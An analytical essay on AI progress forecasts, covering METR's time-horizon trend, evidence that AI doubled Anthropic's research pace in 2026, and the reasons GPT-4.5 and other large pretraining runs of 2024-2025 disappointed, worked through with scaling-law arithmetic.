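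Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. In March 2025, exponential growth fit the data much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential. A good fit so far is therefore weak evidence about when growth will stop. One argument suggests that growth will become faster than exponential. A system that could do everything people can do could complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. Nobody knows how sharply the curve would bend. METR points out that this one parameter can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050 in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

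The trend holds up well against errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people tried and tasks that no human completed successfully. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that grows with task length would be worse for the trend. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

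### A suite that models have outgrown

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged suite was "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. Adding more long tasks had helped for a while. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the upper bound was about 5.5 times the central estimate.

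As tasks run out, the results depend more on statistical choices, as METR has warned. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, so it changed the slope of the trend as well as its height. For a time, the chart also had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

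On this view, forecasters should wait until several releases in a row deviate from the trend in the same direction before concluding that the pace of progress has changed. But error bars are several times wider than they were in 2025, so a real change takes more releases to detect.

### What a horizon means for real work

METR does not claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of anyone's job. It reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Human time may also not be the right measure of difficulty for every kind of task. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of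 paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although higher-priced jobs presumably take people longer.

Critics have begun to measure the gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with new data from OpenAI and Google on AI performance in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The benchmark figures were converted from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But other tests also suggest that AI does less well in real work than on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch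 AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November round included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

How much this weakens the case for a steady trend depends on whether the gap is constant. If real work always lags the benchmark by a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it follows the same trend about three years later at a seven-month doubling time, or a year and a half later at three and a half months. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rated their tasks for "messiness", which covers features such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. However, even the messiest tasks were fairly tidy, and every one was scored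 automatically.

If the gap is growing, a forecast for real work needs a slower trend. Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A growing gap would be the most serious objection to using METR's line for timelines, but by the standard that trend-followers apply to everyone else, four months at one company is too short a record to show one.

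### How a steady trend could slow down

If steady progress comes from steady growth in inputs, progress should slow when that growth slows. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Suppose the compute behind frontier models grew at the same rates as chip sales, and better methods tripled its effectiveness every year (an invented figure). Effective compute would have grown 6 × 3 = 18-fold a year before the change and 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold after it. On a logarithmic scale, the new rate is 70% of the old one. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a doubling time of seven months lengthens to ten.

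The record doesn't fit this simple version, because growth in chip sales had already slowed by 2024, and horizons then grew faster. One possible reason is that developers moved more of their compute into RL. RL compute can grow much faster than total compute while its share is small. Raising RL from 1% to 50% of training compute increases it fiftyfold, but a developer can do that only once. After that, RL compute can grow little faster than the total. Better methods might still make up for the slower growth, especially if AI does more of the research, a possibility METR takes seriously in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

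A slowdown of this kind would mostly affect the later part of a timeline. Companies have already ordered the chips for the next few models, so the chance of reaching a milestone by 2028 would barely change. If AI had not reached it by then, each further doubling would take longer, and the remaining probability would spread over many more years.

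## The view that progress has sped up

By late 2026 some forecasters had stopped waiting for more deviations from the old trend and concluded that progress had sped up. Their main evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. If this is why progress sped up, better models could speed it up again, and a timeline that assumes any constant rate would be too long.

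### METR's assessment at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Anthropic also showed the team its metrics on pretraining and RL and its forecasts for a future model, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI). However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

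The published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

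Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that part of the apparent speed-up never happened. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would mean that the speed-up is real but the wider comparison partly hides it.

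Mowshowitz says that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators consider it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

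### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the speed-up much better than its cause.

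The published interviews are mixed. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but they described "signs of life". The forum user dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

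AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through more physical compute and better methods. If methods supply half that growth and physical compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If methods supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

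The next step uses a simple formula in which researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers today need a tenfold speed-up, meaning each would do ten days' work in a day. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

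This calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't also be evidence that AI did. But it does make the claim testable, because under this formula AI could not have doubled overall progress if it had only doubled researchers' output. Anthropic's staff informally put the benefit of their internal models at about twelvefold, which is high enough. The figure is still a self-report, and people can easily mistake faster coding for faster research.

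### METR's measurements in November

METR's capability update of 20 November is separate evidence, because Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Some of those abilities have continued to grow exponentially, which makes it harder to argue that the fast pace of the past two years was a brief burst. This growth isn't in itself evidence of another speed-up, because a time horizon that keeps doubling at the same interval is growing at a constant rate.

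Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and they had also failed to design evaluations that METR's staff could use. Newsroom America explains that RL is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weakness on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

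These results fit METR's account of Anthropic quite well. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to try. But as coding gets faster, those choices take up a larger share of research time. Unless models also get better at making them, further gains in coding will speed up research less and less.

### Did Anthropic's reasoning gain arrive late?

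*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of running notes still being updated after METR's assessment came out, gives an alternative explanation that doesn't depend on help from AI. The rate of improvement in the best ECI scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate didn't speed up then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025.

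So each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. If the coding help that arrived in 2025 had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original rate, but it is not. Nobody credited AI agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 were too weak to help much. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from large-scale RL, a year later.

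The timing is a problem for this explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in early 2025, well before Anthropic's pace changed. The explanation works only if large-scale RL, rather than reasoning itself, arrived late. That is quite possible, but METR saw Anthropic's data on RL and on the compute used in each stage of training, and it still attributed the current pace mostly to AI. OpenAI may also have sped up a second time, since its pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, though gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes that to two years of ordinary human research producing results all at once.

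METR and nostalgebraist could both be partly right. Large-scale RL may have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance may have sustained it after the easy gains ran out. However, OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 stayed roughly constant without much help from agents, so a year of sustained progress at Anthropic doesn't require such help either. The objection weakens the case for the 80% figure but not for the doubling.

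### Did Mythos cause a jump?

Another possibility is that much of the change came from one unusually good model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was the first model in a family more capable than Opus. dprkay redrew METR's chart of AECI scores in several ways and found that a sudden jump at Mythos also fits, if the scores then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from an early version of Mythos Preview gives a factor of 1.69.

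It is reasonable to allow for a delay, because researchers need time to learn how to use a new model, and the models they build with it take months to train. If AI assistance explains a change of pace that began in late 2025, an earlier model such as Claude Opus 4.5 must have started it, because Mythos came too late. However, a curve with a jump has an extra number to adjust, so it will tend to fit the data a little better even if there was no jump.

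When internal models are included, the scores keep rising too fast for a single jump at Mythos to explain them, and the estimated speed-up goes from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that the rate of progress changed in addition to the jump. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and no change in the rate afterwards.

If Anthropic trained Mythos with far more compute than its predecessors, the jump might be hard to repeat. METR's finding about compute counts against this, although dprkay suspects that it applies only to the slope and not to the jump. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Mythos could still be an exception.

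Newer scores have stayed on the faster trend since the jump, with no clear sign of a further speed-up. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss and AECI trends in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, highlights an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. A commenter there puts the gain over Anthropic's best internal model in September at 4.5 points in about two months, or 27 points a year. That matches the 27 to 29 points a year in dprkay's fits for the Mythos models.

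Although dprkay questions METR's chart, dprkay reaches a similar conclusion, guessing that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and is about twice the old one now. That would be worse news than a single doubling in late 2025, because it would mean the pace is still rising.

### A one-time gain or a feedback loop

The cause of a speed-up matters because a one-time gain shifts the curve of progress, while a feedback loop keeps making it steeper. Suppose a forecaster measures the distance to a milestone in years of progress at the old pace. A one-time gain might add one year's worth of progress, after which the old pace returns. A lasting improvement in method might double the pace permanently. In a feedback loop, the pace also doubles at first, but better AI then speeds up research, and each further two years' worth of progress takes three-quarters as long as the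 previous two. With these invented numbers, the waiting times in years are as follows.

| Distance at the old pace | No change | One-time gain | Pace doubles once | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 8 | 3.6 |

The one-time gain brings every milestone forward by a year, and the doubled pace halves every wait. The feedback loop has its largest effect on distant milestones. Under its assumptions, no milestone is more than four years away, because 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … adds up to 4. But the nearest milestone arrives after one year in all three cases, so a forecaster can't tell from one year of double progress which change is happening.

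A feedback loop keeps accelerating only if AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. If each step took 1.25 times as long as the last instead of 0.75 times, the milestone that was eight years away at the old pace would take 5.8 years, and by then progress would have slowed to roughly that pace again. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but cost could become one. dprkay estimates that the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers were using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, it can double only a few more times before becoming unaffordable.

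The three hypotheses predict different things for the next few releases.

| Hypothesis | Anthropic's next models | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Late gain from large-scale RL | About 27 to 29 AECI points a year, slowing once RL compute can grow no faster than total compute | No second doubling at OpenAI |
| Jump at Mythos and a smaller change of slope | A steady rise in the Mythos family; Opus models catch up, then slow; another jump only with another new family | Jumps when they introduce much stronger model families |
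| Feedback loop | More than 29 points a year, with the rate still rising | A similar speed-up wherever AI does as much of the research |

The Opus models offer the earliest test of the jump hypothesis. In dprkay's fit they are gaining 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models, perhaps because Anthropic can train them on the larger models' output. If both trends continued, the Opus models would soon overtake Mythos. If the Opus models slow down, they were probably just catching up, but if the Mythos models speed up instead, a feedback loop becomes more likely.

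Detecting a feedback loop from the scores will take longer. At a constant 29 points a year, the score would rise 14.5 points in six months. If the pace increased steadily by a third over a year, the score would rise 15.7 points in the first six months. That 1.2-point difference is smaller than the 2.3-point gap between two AECI figures Anthropic has published for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. After a full year the difference would be nearly five points, enough to notice if Anthropic keeps calculating the index the same way.

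## The disappointing pretraining runs of 2024 and 2025

Two years before METR's staff measured an acceleration at Anthropic, news from the leading laboratories suggested a slowdown. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, developers delayed, withheld or soon withdrew several of the largest models they had trained, and some forecasters lengthened their timelines. Whether those forecasters were right depends on why the runs disappointed. There is less evidence that the scaling law had broken than there is for any other explanation.

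### Orion

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. Its main example was Orion, the company's next big model. Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?* quotes the report's description of Orion's gain over GPT-4 as "far smaller" than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. Orion also wasn't reliably better than GPT-4 at coding.

Bloomberg soon reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, in a story NDTV reprinted as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Insiders said that Orion had done badly on unfamiliar coding questions, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. Google's next Gemini model fell short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus, but by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

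These accounts came from anonymous employees, and none included a loss or a compute figure. A model can fall below expectations because the expectations were too high. In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) gave a conflicting account of Claude 3.5 Opus, writing that it had scaled as it should and that Anthropic kept it in-house because using it to improve the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more profitable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later denied that a larger model had played any part in training Sonnet.

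### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Kahn (2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*) that the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. In a recorded talk about the project, a team member said that each major GPT number stood for a hundredfold increase, according to notes on the transcript by Lockwood, an engineer. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 means about ten times the compute.

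OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's size. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* relays an outside estimate that the model had five times GPT-4's parameters and was trained on twice as much data, which also comes to ten times the compute. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared the model's scores with those of GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
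|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table, and its biggest lead over o3-mini was in factual knowledge, which a larger pretraining run should improve most. But it scored far below o3-mini in mathematics and software repair, the areas that customers and the press were watching. It also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input tokens and 15 times as much for output tokens, at $75 and $150 per million (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*).

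GPT-4.5 was poorly received. OpenAI's testers preferred it to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. When Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, ran a public poll on pairs of answers from the two models, voters preferred GPT-4o's in four rounds out of five. Karpathy thought everything about GPT-4.5 was "a little bit better", in ways that were hard to point to, and recalled having the same trouble finding prompts that separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.5.

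OpenAI set modest expectations for GPT-4.5. Sam Altman warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". In the system card, a technical document released alongside the model, OpenAI (2025) called it "not a frontier model", but deleted that line within hours. The system card also includes METR's estimate that the model had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, though METR tested an earlier version in a harness tuned for a different model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same week, had a horizon of about an hour. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers.

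### What the scaling law predicted

Most commentary on GPT-4.5 skipped an obvious check, which is to ask how much better a model with ten times the compute should be. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, often called the Chinchilla law after the model that accompanied it, has the published constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With those values the formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

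The calculation also needs GPT-4's training compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates it in three ways. Leaked figures of 280 billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for each token) and 13 trillion tokens give 6 × 2.8×10^11 × 1.3×10^13, or about 2×10^25 operations. Leaked hardware figures, 25,000 chips running for 90 days at a third of their top speed, give the same answer. Multiplying GPT-3's 3×10^23 operations by a hundred gives 3×10^25.

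DeepMind's rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, compute is then 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(compute / 120). For 2×10^25 operations, that gives 408 billion parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens. The next table gives the same calculation for runs a hundred times smaller, ten times larger and a hundred times larger.

| Compute (operations) | 2×10^23 | 2×10^25 | 2×10^26 | 2×10^27 |
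|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 41 billion | 408 billion | 1.3 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| Training tokens, D | 0.8 trillion | 8.2 trillion | 26 trillion | 82 trillion |
| Loss from finite size, A/N^a | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Loss from finite data, B/D^b | 0.190 | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.052 |
| Total loss, L | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.79 | 1.76 |

Under the scaling law, ten times GPT-4's compute lowers the loss from 1.84 to 1.79, a fall of 0.042 before rounding. The hundredfold increase that ends at GPT-4's scale lowers it by 0.145. The law therefore predicted a "far smaller" improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with less than a third of the reduction in loss.

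A fall of 0.042 in loss per token raises the probability of each correct token by only about 4% on average, but it makes a correct passage of 100 tokens roughly 70 times as probable. You can't tell from the fall in loss alone whether users would notice.

The law also accounts for a detail of the Orion leaks that sounded damning. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Orion matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training and yet ended up only modestly better. The formula gives nearly the same result. A model with 1.3 trillion parameters that has seen a quarter of its 26 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.83, level with the finished GPT-4. The other three-quarters of the run lower it by only 0.034. (The formula describes finished runs, and a run in progress usually has a slightly higher loss.)

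DeepMind fitted its constants to models of at most 16 billion parameters, so this calculation extrapolates to models 25 to 80 times larger, with different data and a different architecture. The absolute losses therefore mean little for OpenAI's models, but the comparison between steps is more reliable. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's data in 2024 and got different constants, under which the tenfold step lowers the loss by even less, about 0.03.

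If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with ten times the physical compute of GPT-4, and its methods had also become several times more efficient, the step in effective compute was much larger than tenfold, and people were right to expect more from GPT-4.5. The system card says GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", which is ambiguous but may mean that the tenfold figure already includes better methods.

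### Did GPT-4.5 fall short of the law?

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, that "GPT 4.5 really is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm." According to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, Chen said that the company projects each model's performance from all its earlier ones, and that GPT-4.5 performed as a model with that number should. Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders had no loss figures to compare until OpenAI published its curve in November 2026.

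tmychow's independent check supports Chen. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, presumably with similar methods. tmychow fitted benchmark scores to their pretraining compute, extended the line to GPT-4.5 and found the model on the line or slightly above it. Benchmarks also reflect post-training, which had improved since GPT-4, so this is weaker evidence than a loss would be. The wide gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index points the same way.

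So GPT-4.5 probably improved about as much as the scaling law predicted, but less than people had hoped. OpenAI is partly to blame for the disappointment, because it had encouraged those hopes and, if the former employees are right, shared them. But even if the scaling law holds, that doesn't help a company much when the predicted gains are too small to sell.

### Behemoth, GPT-5 and Gemini 3

Meta's disappointment in the spring of 2025 was Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that Meta used to teach smaller models, according to Crouse (2025), *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. Meta planned internally to release it in April, then postponed it to June and later to "fall or later", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Nusca (2025), *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. Engineers were struggling to improve it. Capital Brief's *Meta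 delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* adds that the run had suffered from "training challenges" and that staff doubted the model was enough of an advance to release. Meta still had not released it by the end of 2025.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not follow OpenAI's convention of a hundredfold increase in training compute per generation, which would have required more than 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of it went on experiments.

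A run of the traditional size was barely possible anyway. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (AI chips) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 operations would probably have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and test new methods. Josh You did not expect a run of that size before 2027.

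Signs of real trouble at OpenAI emerged late in 2025. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely released frontier model since GPT-4o, in May 2024. That is true only if GPT-4.5 doesn't count. Outside tests of OpenAI models' knowledge of events in successive months suggest that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all derive from one base model. Reusing a base model for a year and a half doesn't prove that its intended replacements failed, since the company may have found a cheaper way to improve its models. But in December press reports said that Chen had told colleagues OpenAI had solved key problems in pretraining, which implies that its pretraining had been in some difficulty.

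Google reported the opposite experience. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining as well as better post-training, and said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as the team had ever seen, with "no walls in sight". Google gave no loss or compute figures, so the gain may have come more from better data or architecture than from a larger run. But Google had been one of the three companies in Bloomberg's story a year earlier, so whatever had held Gemini back then was evidently not a permanent limit on pretraining.

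### Why a large run can disappoint

At least six explanations fit a disappointing run, and they have very different consequences for a timeline.

| Explanation | Evidence that would single it out | Effect on a timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering failure | Loss above the fitted curve, and a repaired run that returns to it | A delay of months |
| Poor or scarce data | Weak results where data was thin, which better data then fixes | Later dates slip if substitutes for human text fail |
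| Weak post-training | Large gains when the developer gives the same base model more RL | Little, or slightly earlier |
| Comparison with reasoning models | Clear gains over the real predecessor, losses only to models that reason | None |
| Serving cost | Good scores, a high price, continued use inside the company | Wide use comes later, but automated research need not |
| True diminishing returns | Little advantage over a smaller model after equal post-training, at several laboratories | Later dates |

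**Engineering.** No single cluster had enough chips to train GPT-4.5, so OpenAI spread the run over several, and hardware failures were frequent at first. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the team's talk, describes a bug in a simple summing function in PyTorch, the software library OpenAI used. Several apparently unrelated faults disappeared once engineers fixed it. However, the team said that test loss had scaled predictably, which suggests that these problems delayed GPT-4.5 more than they worsened it. Engineering trouble is a better explanation for Behemoth and OpenAI's later runs than for GPT-4.5.

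**Data.** The shortage of code is one sign of a data problem. Another is that OpenAI trained Orion partly on text from its earlier models, which employees said made Orion too similar to those models. A member of the GPT-4.5 team said in the talk that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that OpenAI had since become "much more data bound" on some aspects of the data.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much scarce data matters. With five times the parameters and only twice the tokens, as in the outside estimate, the loss falls by 0.037 instead of 0.042. With ten times the parameters and no extra tokens, it falls by 0.025. Scarce data therefore modestly reduces the gain from one tenfold increase in compute, but the reduction grows with each further increase if the supply of data stays fixed. The formula also treats all tokens as equally useful, whereas more forum comments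 may improve a model's predictions of forum comments without helping it write software.

The post-training and comparison explanations overlap. GPT-4.5 went through conventional post-training but did not learn to reason at length, and most reviewers compared it with models that had. They also compared it with GPT-4o, which had two years of improvements over the original GPT-4. You believes OpenAI's own staff were dismayed that GPT-4.5 coded worse than a smaller Claude model. A fair test of pretraining would compare GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o after the same RL, but OpenAI has not published one.

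GPT-4.5's high price was partly a hardware problem. A model runs efficiently only if its parameters fit in the memory of closely connected chips. A reply posted under *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that the best size for a model with GPT-4.5's compute might be around 7 trillion parameters, which take up about 7 terabytes at one byte each. The best eight-chip server of the time held only 1.5 terabytes, while the racks Nvidia began shipping in quantity in 2025 held 13.7. Long chains of thought would have multiplied the cost of running the model on the older servers. The newer hardware eased the problem without any advance in AI research.

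**Diminishing returns** are certain in one sense, because they are built into the scaling law. They matter for a timeline if returns fell faster than the law implies, or if lower loss stopped making models more useful. Nothing public from 2024 or 2025 shows that returns fell faster. The possibility that lower loss stopped helping is harder to dismiss, given Karpathy's poll and the doubts at Meta and Anthropic, but each of those cases also has a plausible explanation in another row of the table.

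### The argument from OpenAI's own choices

OpenAI knew more than anyone outside the company, and it chose not to build its next flagship on GPT-4.5, its largest model. It applied its reasoning training to smaller models, stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers, and made GPT-5 with less compute. The argument is that OpenAI would have trained GPT-4.5 to reason if a bigger base model were worth having. These decisions are better evidence than Chen's interviews because a wrong decision would have cost OpenAI money.

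A company's choice to spend on post-training instead of pretraining shows which investment was better, but pretraining may still have been worthwhile. Epoch AI gives illustrative costs of $200 million for pretraining a model like GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add $4 million. Epoch AI thinks that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. A company facing those costs would put its next dollar into post-training even if pretraining were working exactly as the scaling law predicts.

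Other factors favored the same choice. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, OpenAI didn't have enough good training tasks to use a bigger RL budget well, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. OpenAI didn't think it had time to teach GPT-4.5 to reason.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. The forecaster thinks OpenAI would have moved to smaller models with 95% probability if it had, and with 80% probability if it hadn't, because RL offered gains for little compute. Seeing OpenAI make the move should then raise the forecaster's estimate from 30% to only about 34%.

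Epoch AI expected the rapid growth of post-training to end within about a year. If OpenAI had still avoided larger pretraining runs once RL cost as much as pretraining, that would have been much better evidence of a limit. Instead, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026.

### How much the runs should have moved a timeline

*How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* argues that if the success of pretraining from GPT-2 to GPT-4 shortened someone's timeline, its failure should lengthen that timeline again, though not all the way back, because other ways to improve models have since appeared. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) also treats pretraining as stalled, and argues that timelines should lengthen because RL will soon become too expensive to replace it.

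The symmetry holds only if pretraining really had failed, and the evidence for that was poor. One commenter under the post also objects that pretraining only has to continue until it produces a base model that, with RL, can automate machine-learning research. Someone who expected that threshold to be close in 2025 had little reason to care what happened to scaling beyond it.

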